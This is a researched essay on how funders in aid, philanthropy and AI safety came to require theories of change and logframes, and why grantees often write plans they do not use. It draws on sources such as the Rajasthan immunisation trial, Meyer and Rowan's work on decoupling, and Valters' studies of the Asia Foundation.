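# Theories of change written for funders in aid, philanthropy and AI safety

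## What theories of change are and how funders came to require them

A theory of change explains how and why someone expects a set of activities to lead to an intended result, and states the assumptions behind each step. Charities, aid agencies and research groups write them to plan their work, and evaluators use them to decide what to measure. Many funders also want to see one before they award a grant. This demand is contentious because an applicant who needs the money has a reason to write a good theory of change whether or not anyone will work from it. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a gap between what an organisation formally states and what it does day to day.

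Two older formats are closely related to theories of change. A logic model is a diagram or table that lists inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact in order, often without the reasons that link them. A logical framework, or logframe, is a matrix, usually four rows by four columns, that sets out a project's objectives, indicators, sources of evidence and assumptions. People in the field use all three names loosely. For example, Cieslik and Leeuwis, in *Theorising Theories of Change in International Development*, call the four-by-four matrix a logic model.

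### One programme, written three ways

In rural Rajasthan, in north-western India, vaccines were free, yet only 22% of one- to two-year-olds had received the basic set. Krishnan (2017), in *Theory of Change*, a lecture for the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), which runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, gives causes on both sides of the clinic door. On any given workday 45% of the auxiliary nurse midwives were absent. Parents, for their part, had to give up earnings now for a benefit that was distant and invisible, and some distrusted public clinics. The programme's answer was a camp in each village on a fixed day every month, a kilogram of lentils for each immunisation, and a set of steel plates once a child had completed the course. (When Charity Entrepreneurship, a nonprofit that trains people to found charities, retold the case in 2023, the lentils had turned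 into cash. The logic is the same.)

As a logic model, the programme fits on one line:

> Money, nurses, vaccine and lentils → monthly camps → camps open on schedule and lentils handed over → parents bring their children, and bring them back → more children fully immunised → fewer deaths

The order is clear enough, but the reader has to supply the reasons. Krishnan also converts the programme into a logframe, here slightly shortened:

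| Level | Objective | Indicator | Source of evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | More children immunised | Share of children immunised | Household survey | Vaccine supply is adequate; parents do not have second thoughts |
| Outcome | Parents attend the camps repeatedly | Share attending follow-up camps | Household survey; immunisation cards | Parents have the time to come |
| Outputs | Camps reliably open; incentives delivered | Share of camps open as scheduled; bags of lentils delivered | Camp records; random audits | Staff show up and give out the incentives properly |
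| Inputs | Camps and incentives established | Share of camps built and working | Random audits | Materials, money and staff suffice |

One reads the matrix from the bottom row up. A manager could use it to run the programme, and an auditor could use it to check the programme. It lists the assumptions in a few words each, but has no room to explain why parents who had passed up a free vaccine would come for lentils.

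Writing a theory of change for the camps means asking what must be true for each step to lead to the next. Money and nurses produce a working camp only if the nurses show up, which no one could assume in Rajasthan, and hand out the lentils every time. An open camp leads to a first visit if parents hear about it, trust it, and value a kilogram of lentils (worth about 40 rupees) more than the hours they lose. A first visit leads to full vaccination if the camp has vaccine in stock and parents keep returning for the course, which takes at least five visits. Vaccination saves lives if the vaccines work and the diseases they prevent are common among the children who come.

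Krishnan's chain stops at immunisation and omits the step to lives saved. Charity Entrepreneurship considers that a mistake because a planner who aims for immunisation may pick an area with a good network of clinics, where immunisation is easy to increase, while one who aims to save lives would look for a place with a high burden of disease. Innovations for Poverty Action (2024), which uses the same lentil example, starts its version from the deaths.

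Researchers tested this chain in a randomised trial. By Krishnan's figures, 6% of children were fully immunised in comparison villages, 17% in villages with camps alone, and 38% in villages with camps and lentils. (The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Evidence Summary for a Childhood Immunization Campaign with Incentives* (2017) gives 39% for the last group, at about $13 per targeted child, and cautions that all the villages were in one area.) Dependable camps alone were not enough, and the lentils accounted for more than half of the gain. Even with lentils, about six in ten children missed part of the course, so some assumption in the chain still failed for most families. Krishnan uses the chain to distinguish a failure of implementation, in which the camps never open, from a failure of theory, in which they open as planned but parents stay away.

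3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which funds evaluations and presses its applicants for a theory of change, complains that people often add assumptions to a logframe and call it a theory of change. Its example of the harm this does is the farmer field school, which trains some farmers in better methods and relies on them to teach their neighbours. A systematic review found gains for the farmers who attended but no evidence of any for their neighbours. An economist might have predicted this, because the neighbours are competitors. By 3ie's standard, the lentils need an explanation supported by some evidence. One possible explanation is that parents put off a visit because it is inconvenient now and its benefit is far off, so a small reward on the day is enough to persuade them to go. If distrust of clinics were the main obstacle, lentils should have made little difference,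 but in the trial they made a large one.

### From the logframe to the theory of change

The logframe came first. MacArthur (1993), in *The Logical Framework*, traces it to the US Agency for International Development (USAID), where officials in the late 1960s wanted a systematic link between a project's design and its evaluation years later. The consulting firm Practical Concepts Incorporated designed the logframe as a four-by-four matrix. The proposal dates from 1970, and from 1971 USAID required a matrix in the papers for technical assistance projects before final approval. Most aid agencies later adopted the logframe in some form.

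The logframe required more thought than its reputation suggests, and a properly completed one contained a good part of a theory of change. Before it, a planner could describe a road project as money and gravel that turn into a road. With the matrix, planners also had to say what people would use the road for and which national objective that use would serve. Canada's aid agency called each step up the matrix a hypothesis, with the uncertainty greatest at the top, where outside influences matter most. MacArthur noted that no version could be neutral. A donor lists the host government's behaviour among its assumptions, while farmers drawing up a matrix for the same project would worry about other people. There were also early signs of neglect. A 1984 USAID review of 263 project evaluations found many cases in which the original assumptions were no longer relevant after a few years and nobody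 had changed them.

American anti-poverty work did much to spread the phrase "theory of change". In the early 1990s foundations such as Ford, Pew and Annie E. Casey were funding "comprehensive community initiatives", which tried to improve a poor neighbourhood's services, schools, health care and economy all at once. Evaluators could count outcomes in these neighbourhoods but had trouble saying what had caused them. The sociologist Carol Weiss addressed this problem in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, written in 1995 for the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation. She proposed that evaluators identify the theories a programme's staff were already acting on, set them out in fine detail, and collect data on each step to see where the theories broke down.

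Weiss's example was a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people, which she split into fifteen "micro-steps", from hearing about the course, through regular attendance and good teaching, to being hired and staying in the job. If each step held nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about one person in five would get to the end. Weiss did not give this figure, but she noted that the best of these programmes raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent, and she attributed the small gains to the weak links.

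Most of her claims for the method were about evaluation. She said it would focus effort on the questions that mattered, let findings build up across programmes, and carry more weight with policymakers and the public. She also thought it would help with planning, because practitioners who have to state their assumptions discover that they disagree. She imagined a preschool teacher who believes in unconditional affection, working under a supervisor who wants children to earn approval by learning their numbers, so that each undoes the other's work. Some programme developers told her the exercise was worth as much to them as the evaluation's results. But few large evaluations of this kind existed, so she thought it was too early to make grandiose promises. She expected many staff to dislike the task and some theories to be too vague to test.

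Weiss was writing about initiatives that already had funding. She saw no need for an initiative to settle on a single theory while there was little evidence, and suggested that evaluators follow several at once. An applicant for funding, by contrast, has one box on a form to fill in and a reviewer to convince.

Her paper became a classic, according to Rallis, a former president of the American Evaluation Association and a student of Weiss. By 2010, half of the American nonprofits in one survey reported having a theory of change, and nearly 80% of those had written or revised it within the previous year. Forti (2012) cites the survey in *Six Theory of Change Pitfalls to Avoid* and says that some organisations wrote theirs voluntarily and others because funders or board members asked.

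Paul Brest, then president of the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, argued that funders should ask for theories of change in *The Power of Theories of Change*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2010. Impact is slow to appear and hard to measure, he argued, so until the measurements come in, a funder has to rely on the plausibility of the theory and its judgement of the organisation's leaders. He added that confidence in the theory justifies a funder's patience, and that evaluators need a theory to know which variables to look at. Brest wanted funders to expect stronger evidence from older organisations, as the Edna McConnell Clark Foundation did with the youth programmes it backed. A young organisation needed a plausible theory and some encouraging stories, an older one needed comparisons with similar young people outside the programme, and a mature one needed rigorous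 evaluations such as randomised trials.

Brest was answering critics inside philanthropy. Susan Berresford, a former president of the Ford Foundation, had complained of the "wearying and unnecessary demands" that funders' strategic planning put on applicants. The philanthropy adviser Sean Stannard-Stockton held that a theory of change suits stable conditions and that social problems change too fast for one, so funders should concentrate on building good organisations. Others wanted funders simply to trust community leaders. Brest conceded that advocacy groups' circumstances can change with an election and said funders should leave these groups free to experiment with different theories, but he did not change his main argument. A later writer in Alliance magazine called the article "not just deeply, but triumphantly wrong".

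Brest's case is weakest where it lets a plausible theory stand in for evidence of results. His main example is KIPP, a network of American charter schools that had a clear theory, attracted a large gift and then posted good results. A funder cannot learn from one success, picked after the results were known, how often equally plausible theories fail. Brest's argument also changes the purpose of a theory of change. Weiss wanted staff to expose the doubtful links in their own programme so that someone could test them. Once funders use a theory's plausibility to help decide who gets the money, applicants have a reason to play down those links.

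Aid agencies were moving in the same direction. The UK's Department for International Development (DFID) began to work formally with theories of change in 2010 and soon commissioned a study of how others were using them. *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development* (Vogel 2012) draws on 40 interviews with staff of 25 organisations: nine donor agencies, seven international NGOs, and nine research and training bodies. The interviewees shared no single definition or set method, though most agreed on the main elements, with assumptions at the centre. Many saw the new interest as an attempt to recover the thinking that the logframe's designers had wanted, which contracts and standard templates had since squeezed out. They said that people writing weak logframes put anything too hard to deal with in the assumptions column. Vogel's crude example is "Policymakers will read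 the research", which means that if they do not, the failure counts as outside the project's scope.

Most of the interviewees found the exercise energising, and Vogel describes one case in which it changed a plan. DFID's team in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was designing a new roads programme and admitted that earlier ones had built roads without clear signs of the development meant to follow. The team asked what else would have to happen for roads to lead to development. The answers led the team to link the programme to DFID's other work in the country and to a UN-managed stabilisation strategy, and to add research because the data were so thin. The setting was about as favourable as the exercise could have, because the team did this before the main decisions and would oversee the programme itself. The programme was still too new to show whether its roads led to more development.

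The review offers only modest evidence that theories of change improve programmes in general. Vogel found organisations partly through recommendation and self-identification, which favours enthusiasts, and judged it too early to tell whether the expected benefits were real. Several interviewees called the theories of change they had seen superficial. Interviewees felt strongly that if donors made theories of change mandatory, they would become a compliance exercise and lose much of their value. A majority preferred to keep the logframe as the compulsory monitoring tool and the theory of change as a voluntary aid to thinking. By then, DFID had already made a theory of change analysis an integral step in its Business Case, the document in which staff argue for a new programme.

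### What funders require now

Accountability Counsel's *Demystifying the Theory of Change Process* (2017) reports that many philanthropic funders required a theory of change with a grant request, for the reasons Brest had given. Cieslik and Leeuwis write that many development donors now demand an explicit and credible one. Neither source gives a count, and a donor's formal rules can be narrower than these general claims suggest.

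Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) took over DFID's work in 2020. The April edition of FCDO's *Programme Operating Framework* (2026) contains 28 mandatory rules for spending programme money, none of which uses the words "theory of change". Rule 8 requires every programme to have an approved business case before it starts. Rule 19 requires staff to review each programme at least once a year against "an agreed results framework or logframe", and Rule 20 provides for restructuring or closing programmes that keep underperforming. The previous autumn's edition, FCDO's *Programme Operating Framework* (2025), came a little closer to requiring a theory of change. Its Rule 7 required staff to set out a programme's intended outcomes, operating context, activities, budget and main risks at an early stage, whereas the 2026 version mentions only "strategic outline approval".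 A theory of change can still come in through the business case template, as it did under DFID, but the yearly review is based on the older logframe or a results framework. Most of Vogel's interviewees wanted roughly this division between the two tools.

USAID, where the logframe began, closed in 2025, so the agency that first made the matrix compulsory no longer asks anyone for one.

Some newer funders and advisers have gone further than the British government. In one post, Charity Entrepreneurship tells foundations to treat a clear theory of change as "table-stakes" for any applicant, because a business with a bad idea soon runs out of revenue while an ineffective charity can keep operating for years. It also admits that it had no theory of change on its own website until it published the post. Charity Entrepreneurship belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence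 and explicit reasoning to work out where money and effort will do the most good. They have made the theory of change a customary part of asking for funds. Many of them support AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some funders in that field use their grant forms to ask for a theory of change in prose, under the name "path to impact".

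## Why an organisation may write a plan it does not use

A charity that writes a theory of change to win a grant and then ignores it may be neither lazy nor dishonest. Sociologists had another explanation for unused plans before funders began asking for theories of change. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) examines why schools, hospitals and government agencies have so many formal plans and procedures when researchers kept finding that daily work did not follow them. The paper illustrates its answer with examples but does not test it. None of the examples is a grant application, but each step of the argument applies to grant applications too.

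### How form and work come apart

The usual explanation for formal procedures is that they help organisations coordinate their work. Meyer and Rowan added a second explanation. People come to see certain features, such as a personnel department or a safety programme, as signs of a competent organisation, and to regard an organisation without them as negligent. A company's economic forecasts can serve this purpose even though "no one may read, understand, or believe them". They reassure investors beforehand, and if the plan fails, managers can use them to show that they were prudent. Similarly, a theory of change on a grant form can make the applicant look like an organisation that thinks about impact. If the project disappoints, both the charity and the grant officer who backed it can point to a sound document.

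How much this matters depends on how easily outsiders can judge the product. A customer can inspect a car and a government can ban it, but a high school graduate is harder to discredit. A school therefore depends less than a carmaker on doing the job well, and more on looking like a proper school. Most grant-funded work is more like schooling, because the funder pays, somebody else benefits, and the results may take years. Brest told funders to rely on a theory's plausibility until measurements are available, which is when Meyer and Rowan would expect form to matter most.

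A standard form may not fit an organisation's particular work, just as a government curriculum may not suit the pupils in a given classroom. A grant applicant has to set out a chain from activities to impact by the application deadline, but a youth worker may learn only in the third month which teenagers turn up. Forms can also contradict each other, so a charity with three funders may have to write three versions of its theory, each ending in the outcome a different funder prefers.

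Meyer and Rowan considered four ways to resolve this and found a drawback in each. Applied to grants, the first is that a charity could refuse to write the document and lose the money. It could follow the document rigidly and risk lock-in, where staff keep following a funded plan after it has proved wrong. It could tell the funder that the document has little to do with the work, which would undermine its application. Or it could promise a better theory next year, and so admit that the present one is no good.

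An organisation can avoid these problems by decoupling, which means keeping the formal plan for outsiders while letting staff work as they see fit. It also states its goals in terms that hide awkward results. A hospital, for example, counts the patients it has treated and plays down how many it cured, and a charity can likewise count the workshops it has run.

This arrangement would not last long if outsiders checked the work against the form. Meyer and Rowan argued that they mostly avoid doing so. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government offices take stated goals at face value, partly because inspection implies that someone may be incompetent or acting in bad faith. A grant officer has similar reasons to compare the annual report with the proposal and leave it there. A site visit takes longer and might reveal that the officer backed the wrong project. (How much a reviewer can learn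 about an applicant from the document is a separate calculation.)

*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) adds that people who impose a requirement do not always believe in it either. Some expect compliance only for show and trust the other side to understand this without being told. An example would be a foundation whose board insists on theories of change while its staff privately consider them a formality.

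None of this requires anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan thought that people in decoupled organisations often act in good faith and work hard behind the scenes to make things work, and they took no position on whether such organisations do less good overall. We also cannot infer from their argument how common unused plans are. In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) studied strategic plans in 80 nonprofits around San Francisco and classed 24 of the plans as having no effect on daily work, fewer than they had expected from the theory.

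### Plans that hold supporters together

For Meyer and Rowan, the form's contents hardly matter as long as it is respectable. Mosse (2004), in *Is Good Policy Unimplementable?*, argues that the contents serve a purpose. He spent more than twelve years as a consultant to a British-funded farming project in western India. The project, run by a large fertiliser cooperative, began in 1992 in poor villages of the Bhil, a tribal people. Its design relied on "participation", the idea that villagers would decide what they needed and that this would lead to better and longer-lasting farming programmes.

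The word suited nearly everyone. British aid officials, who were facing public criticism, could use it to show that they had turned towards the poor. Plant breeders and anthropologists on the design team could each read their own goals into it. The cooperative had no obvious reason to promote low-cost farming among people who bought almost no fertiliser, but a prestigious foreign project improved its standing with the government, which allocated fertiliser quotas. Mosse concluded that a project design serves mainly to win and keep political support. Its vagueness lets many people support it but makes it a poor guide to action.

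Farmers in the villages cared most about fertile soil, cattle, fodder and water for irrigation. Visitors praised the project as a model of participation, but its planning meetings kept ending in plans for earthworks against soil erosion. Earthworks met numerical targets, used up budgets, gave engineers work and provided villagers with wages. Staff who spent too long finding out what people wanted appeared to be underperforming.

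Then the donor's thinking changed. In 1995, evaluators complained of too much participation and too little impact. The review team that followed told the project to rewrite its logframe, changing the stated purpose from a participatory approach to better livelihoods, but did not ask it to change what it did.

This is only one project, and Mosse, who helped build its image, calls his account an interested interpretation. The case is also a reason not to treat an unused plan as proof of bad work. Later studies found that villagers thought the project had done them considerable good, though households with more and better land gained most. Mosse also notes that the money would never have reached the Bhil villages without a design that appealed to donors.

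In *Can theories of change reflect the realities of international development?*, a blog post for the London School of Economics, Valters (2013) applied Mosse's argument to theories of change. The Asia Foundation, an American nonprofit, had supported community mediation boards in Sri Lanka for over 20 years. The basic aims of this work were always to take cases away from clogged courts and give people a cheap, accessible way to settle disputes. But the larger purpose given in the foundation's documents for donors changed over time. It included conflict prevention, then "social harmony" after the civil war ended in 2009, and then better "state-society relations", at about the time DFID adopted that phrase.

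Valters suspected that purposes which change with the funding cycle are short-term stories more than real long-term goals. The post adds that mediation may have had these wider effects anyway. A year later, Valters returned to the subject with interviews from several of the foundation's offices. *Theories of Change in International Development* (Valters, 2014) describes a case in Nepal where donor fashion was not the only cause, because the claims for mediation had grown partly in response to changes that project sites reported and nobody had foreseen.

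### Dependence on one funder

Relying on a single funder should make all of this stronger. A charity with ten equal funders risks a tenth of its income when it tells one of them that an assumption is doubtful, while a charity with one funder risks all of it. The single funder's vocabulary also becomes the only one worth learning. The programmes that Valters studied in four countries drew on the same DFID funding scheme, and the foundation justified all of them as improving state-society relations. Two senior staff in Sri Lanka said that the process would be "much more solid" without the donor.

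The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. In the San Francisco study, Bromley and colleagues found that nonprofits with several sources of funding were more likely to have a strategic plan, but they found no link between diverse funding and whether the plan affected the work. Nonprofits where planning had become routine were about as likely to have first planned for short-term reasons, often a funder's request, as those where the plan had no effect (90% and 88%). The sample was small, and strategic plans are related to theories of change but not the same, but the result is evidence against the simple account that a funder's demand leads to a plan with no effect.

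An organisation that depends on one funder probably works harder on whatever that funder checks. If the funder reads only documents, it will get good documents. A sole funder who visits the project and asks why the team made its last three decisions has more power than any one of ten small donors to make the work and the plan match.

### Five signs of a ritual document

A ritual document is one that an organisation produces because someone expects it, but that the people doing the work do not use to make decisions. Nobody can directly observe whether a document is one, but an outsider could look for five signs.

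1. **The work came first.** Writing a theory of change to justify activities already chosen is called retrofitting. Mosse saw on looking back that the conceptual work had followed the action. Dated budgets and job advertisements can show the order. This sign is weak by itself, because Weiss wanted evaluators to write down the theories of programmes that were already running.

2. **Fundraisers or consultants wrote it.** The people who will do the work then have little stake in it. Bromley and colleagues found that staff or others beyond the director and board had joined in the planning at 90% of the nonprofits where it became routine, against 67% of those where the plan had no effect. There are exceptions. An academic adviser wrote the Asia Foundation's theory for local government in Timor-Leste and made it deliberately abstract, yet researchers found that the local team understood its objectives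 well.

3. **Nobody consults it when making decisions.** Some of the San Francisco directors could not find their plan, or described it as a doorstop. The head of a music programme for inner-city children, by contrast, wanted each employee's work plan to be based on it. Minutes from a meeting that cut a budget or moved staff would show which kind of plan an organisation has.

4. **Nobody revises it when an assumption fails.** A programme director in the Philippines told Valters of sometimes going through three versions in a day. Other offices reopened theirs largely because DFID required it. The reason for a revision matters more than the number of revisions: the Indian farming project rewrote its logframe because the donor had new ideas, which had little to do with anything learned in the villages.

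5. **The funder does nothing when the work departs from it.** A funder who neither notices nor minds had no use for the document after the award. Silence is ambiguous, though, if the funder never promised to check.

Here is an invented case with all five. A charity has run Saturday reading sessions in three libraries for ten years, and one foundation supplies most of its income. This year the foundation's form asks for a theory of change. A freelance fundraiser writes one in two days. In it, volunteers read with children, the children then read at home with their parents, and their reading improves. The stated assumption is that families have books. The foundation awards the grant. In the first term the coordinator phones some parents and learns that most have no children's books at all. The sessions continue unchanged. When a councillor offers a free room, the charity uses its spare money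 to open a fourth site there, and nobody asks how that would affect reading at home. The annual report gives the number of sessions and repeats the original theory of change. The foundation files it and pays the second instalment.

### Three things that look like ritual

If the coordinator had responded to those phone calls by cutting one session a month and using the money to lend books, the work would also have departed from the plan, but the change would have been honest. One of the plan's assumptions had failed, and the charity could have explained that to the foundation in a paragraph. A funder who punishes changes of this kind teaches grantees to hide them, and then has more trouble telling whether a grantee revised its plan or never used it.

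A theory used loosely as a direction is harder to spot. Suppose the director never opens the document but turns down the free room because a fourth site would do nothing for reading at home. The theory has still shaped a decision. One executive in the San Francisco study defended this way of working, saying that plans were useful for knowing "where we would like to go", but that detailed steps and timelines did not fit the real world and following them too closely meant missing other opportunities. One can test such a claim by asking for a decision that would have gone differently under a different theory. An executive who can name one is using the theory; otherwise, the plan may be only a ritual.

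Finally, an organisation can follow its plan and still fail. Say the charity lends the books, the families read together every evening, and the children's reading does not improve. The charity followed its theory, so the foundation has learned that the theory was wrong. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call a related problem a gap between means and ends, and think it is now more common and more consequential than a gap between policy and practice.

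Ramoglou and colleagues describe a successful development charity in Asia that worried about donors' growing doubts over how charities managed aid money, and so began to measure itself by the number of people who benefited. Staff took the measure seriously. They dropped experimental and advocacy projects, whose beneficiaries were hard to count, and repeated projects that produced large numbers. The charity built more toilets, with hardly any evidence that health improved. "In the books it's a success story," said its director for Asia, who considered it a failure. The charity was following a metric, not a theory of change, but a ritual document would have done less harm here, because staff would have filled in the numbers and carried on with their better projects.

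### When the writing helps and the document does not

The benefit of a theory of change may come from writing it rather than from using the document later. For example, staff who have to explain why a reading session should lead to reading at home may notice that participants have no books there and fix the problem. They would then have no further need for the document, and an outsider who saw it unused would miss what writing it had achieved.

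This is a serious objection, and some practitioners' experience supports it. Silas Everett of the Asia Foundation told Valters about a group of young people who wanted money for an online campaign against illegal logging in Cambodia. Everett said he would have had concerns anyway, but after working with theories of change he "asked deeper questions". A colleague in the Philippines had adopted the method mainly because it was "the flavour of the month", but came to believe in it. Both accounts are recollections from people who had put a good deal of time into the exercise, and there was no comparison group. Valters also warned that the critical reflection might be an illusion. Planning can be enjoyable without being useful. The leader of an infertility support group in the San Francisco study remembered long discussions and many decisions, which turned out to be "just fantasies" because the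 group could not afford to hire anyone.

If writing a plan improves an organisation's thinking, the improvement should show in the plan before work starts. An evaluator could compare the activities, budget and intended beneficiaries before and after drafting, and ask staff what prompted each change. If the work is already fixed, drafting can change little, and if a fundraiser drafts the plan alone, any new insight may stay with the fundraiser. The claim that writing improves thinking is therefore most plausible when drafting starts before the work is fixed and involves more people than the fundraiser.

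A funder could run a randomised trial to test the objection that writing a theory of change helps even if nobody uses it afterwards. It would choose applicants whose plans were still open and randomly assign half to write a theory of change. The others would spend the same number of hours on an ordinary work plan, since any two days of thought might help. Assessors who did not know which document each applicant had written would then compare the projects, and return a year later to see which had met unexpected problems and which had achieved more. If the applicants who wrote a theory of change did better even where nobody had opened it again, the objection would be right. If both groups did equally well, any benefit that staff remember probably came from setting aside time to think.

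## How applicants in aid, philanthropy and research write for grant review

A call for proposals makes it harder to draft a theory of change with the people who will do the work, while the plan can still change. The call sets a template, a page limit and a closing date, and most applicants already have staff, skills and commitments they need to keep funding.

The most detailed evidence on what applicants do next comes from aid, where private foundations and governments often fund the same organisations. In *The use and abuse of the logical framework approach*, Bakewell and Garbutt (2005) reviewed how international NGOs used the logframe for Sida, the Swedish government's aid agency, which commissioned the review. Eighteen organisations answered their questionnaire, including donors, consultancies, and NGOs in rich and poor countries. They also interviewed people by telephone and read existing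 research. Everyone spoke anonymously, which probably made them franker. But Bakewell and Garbutt relied heavily on people they already knew, spoke to only one or two people in each organisation, and interviewed nobody outside headquarters. Their review therefore shows which practices exist but doesn't reliably show how common each one is.

### Who writes, and in what order

In the textbook version of writing a logframe, an NGO brings together villagers, local officials and its own staff to analyse the problem, agree on a goal and work out what would achieve it. Somebody summarises the result in a matrix only after they have done this. Some NGOs did work this way, and one took two years to produce the logframe for a water project.

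One NGO at first involved staff, trainers, consultants and partner organisations in writing proposals, but they struggled with the logframe format. The NGO now consults these groups at the beginning and fills in the logframe at the office. In a small organisation, a few "experts" wrote the logframe and then explained it to everyone else.

Bakewell and Garbutt call this role "translator". The office may have made a real plan with the people concerned, but the donor sees only the office's version of it. Donors use different formats, so an NGO with several donors has to translate repeatedly. One respondent translated for colleagues, some with PhDs, who found the logframe difficult and would rather have explained their projects in stories or pictures. The respondent doubted that this helped the donor, since it had probably missed some of the more innovative work. Another NGO limited wider involvement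 so that donors would not see too much of its internal affairs.

Some NGOs went further and kept the logframe out of the field altogether. Their managers reworked projects to fit the donor's current vocabulary, such as "sustainable livelihoods" or "gender mainstreaming", and later wrote their reports to the donor in the office.

The same thing can happen when an NGO is itself the funder. One NGO's Latin American team sent its local partners a spreadsheet of indicators and told them to pick the ones they contributed to. Some partners guessed, correctly, that the NGO could never use so much information, so they hired consultants to fill it in. The demand does not always start with the government donor. A Swedish NGO conceded that Sida's requirements were fairly relaxed, but it made its partners submit logframes anyway because it knew no other way to manage its grants.

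Until 2020, academics applying to Britain's research councils had to write a comparable document, a two-page plan called "Pathways to Impact". Better Bids (2020), a blog on writing research applications, advised them to first write a separate summary of who would benefit from the research and how, then treat each group in the summary as a "target" and describe activities for it. This produces a tidy plan with an activity for every beneficiary, but it is less likely to make anyone reconsider the research, because it starts from a list of people who might want the results.

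### How retrofitting happens

Retrofitting can happen without any intent to mislead the funder. An NGO that drills village wells might have a rig, a crew and a list of villages waiting when its main donor announces a call for projects on women's economic empowerment. The grant writer looks for a link between wells and empowerment and soon finds one. A nearer well saves women two hours a day, they spend the time earning money, and the money gives them more say at home. Each step is plausible. The writer adds "women can find paid work" as an assumption, an indicator for income and a short training course, but the NGO drills in the same villages as it would have without the call.

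Someone who started from women's incomes would have asked early whether those villages had any paid work. The answer might have led them to choose different villages, or to build a road instead of a well. The two documents could look almost identical to a reviewer.

Valters noted that when a theory of change is written years after a programme began, staff already have settled beliefs about what the programme achieves, and these are hard to change. Some are also committed to those beliefs by earlier funding documents, and changing the theory could cause trouble with the donor.

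*The Aid Chain* (Wallace, Bornstein and Chapman, 2006), the most ambitious study of this pressure, traced funding from British donors through British NGOs to organisations in Uganda and South Africa. The research ran from 1999 to 2003. In Britain, the team interviewed more than 15 NGOs, as well as donors that included DFID, the charity Comic Relief and small foundations such as Nuffield, which also paid for much of the South African research. *Negotiating aid* (Bornstein, Hyman and colleagues, 2005) reports on the South African part, in which researchers studied 22 NGOs in depth. They spoke to directors, board members, managers and fieldworkers, and traced several grants from funder to project.

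This design let the researchers compare what donors asked for with what people did in the field, which a survey of head offices cannot do. But it had no comparison group of NGOs free of donors' conditions, and the researchers say they began by suspecting that planning tools were peripheral to the real work of development.

In a 2004 draft of the South African report, Bornstein and colleagues describe how NGOs responded to donors' many conditions, including logframes. A few contested them, suggested improvements or insisted on working in new ways. Many complied and were anxious to prove they were effective. Others agreed to the conditions and then did not follow them, because they lacked the capacity or the conditions made no sense to them. Among NGOs that complied or pretended to, the researchers found a gap between the NGOs' work and how they presented it to funders, along with exaggerated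 claims and a preference for secrecy. Some NGOs said donors' demands had improved them, but these were exceptions.

*The Aid Chain* blames a managerial approach that leaves no room for thinking about power or cultural differences. That is too sweeping a judgment of the tools. Bakewell and Garbutt quote earlier work by Bornstein in which South African managers called the logframe a useful way to summarise a project and check that its design was coherent. In Bakewell and Garbutt's own interviews, managers overseeing many projects liked a short, uniform summary, but people closer to the work were less convinced.

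Funders may also be selecting for writing skill. Bakewell and Garbutt thought that the local NGOs that kept winning foreign money were those that had learned to present their thinking in a logframe. In South Africa, large professional organisations were getting foreign funds while smaller and less formal ones were not. If funders are selecting for writing skill, the theories of change they read could get better every year without any applicant's projects improving.

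*Global Non-Profit Chains and the Challenges of Development Aid Contracting* (Burger, Owens and Prakash, 2018) argues that donors collude and that aid recipients have few buyers for their work, so recipients lack the protection that competition between donors would give them. If so, an applicant who dislikes one donor's form may not be able to go to another. The paper illustrates its argument with three short Ugandan cases.

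### What applicants leave out

Applicants took the assumptions and risks in the last column of a logframe least seriously and spent their time on outcomes and indicators. One of Bakewell and Garbutt's respondents considered that column the most important, because most projects' success depends on how they cope with the unexpected. The respondent thought applicants neglected it because it comes last. Bakewell and Garbutt suggest another reason, which is that a thorough list of risks makes a project look risky. A very thorough list might show that the project's whole causal chain does not work, which would end the chance of funding.

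The matrix also leaves out harm that the applicant expects, because it has rows only for intended results. Aid workers often discuss unintended consequences, good and bad, but some bad results are foreseeable. For example, everyone involved may know that an irrigation scheme will take grazing land from herders. Proposals to try something and see what happens are also hard to fit into the matrix, since the applicant has to name the results in advance.

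Applicants sometimes have better reasons for leaving things out. Tom Parks, then a regional director at the Asia Foundation, said "we simply can't write down" some of the forces behind change in the countries where it worked. A theory of change may become public, and a government that reads a candid account of its own police force may stop the programme. Valters accepted that a politically difficult project may need vague language to get started. The funder still receives a document that omits the most important part of the theory.

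### What the Asia Foundation's staff gained and lost

Valters had closer access to the drafting of theories of change than the other researchers had to logframes. From 2012 the Asia Foundation let researchers from a programme based at the London School of Economics study its work in Nepal, Sri Lanka, Timor-Leste and the Philippines. They generally spent three months in a country. Valters brought their findings together, went back to interview staff in all four offices, interviewed DFID officials, and spent six months as a research fellow at the foundation in Sri Lanka. The foundation was unusually willing to be studied, and DFID funded both the research programme and the work it studied.

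Staff mostly welcomed the exercise. The deputy head of the Nepal office said that logframes treat outside factors "as if they don't matter", whereas a theory of change includes them. Parks had seen the process discredit bad theories. The Philippines office had team members and outsiders regularly challenge its theory. Staff there said the exercise had helped them, but noted that they never had to publish the result.

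But a few people in each country office usually did the drafting. Partners, governments and the people the programmes were for had little part in it, although some of the evidence that staff cited included their views. Green (2014), in *The best evidence yet on how Theories of Change are being used*, picked out this lack of participation as one of the study's most striking findings. The donors who required the theories did not ask for them to reflect how local people thought change happened. In Sri Lanka, the Ministry of Justice was mainly responsible for community mediation, yet the foundation had developed its claims about social harmony and state-society relations independently of the government.

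All the offices felt they should cite evidence but had no consistent way of choosing it. Valters warned against working like a lawyer, who collects whatever supports the case and discards the rest. To varying degrees, the offices did look for evidence to support a story they had already settled on, partly to make a programme more appealing to funders.

In Nepal, claims without strong evidence spread from the theory of change to the foundation's programme staff, and then to the local mediators. This is close to the reverse of decoupling, because the mediators adopted the official account of their work. An evaluator who asked them what their work achieved might hear the donor's language and mistake it for independent confirmation.

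The evidence for the benefits again comes mostly from what staff said about their own thinking. The evidence for the top-down accounts is somewhat stronger, because researchers could compare the documents with what they found in the country. The two findings are compatible, since drafting helped the few people who did it.

### Pathways to Impact

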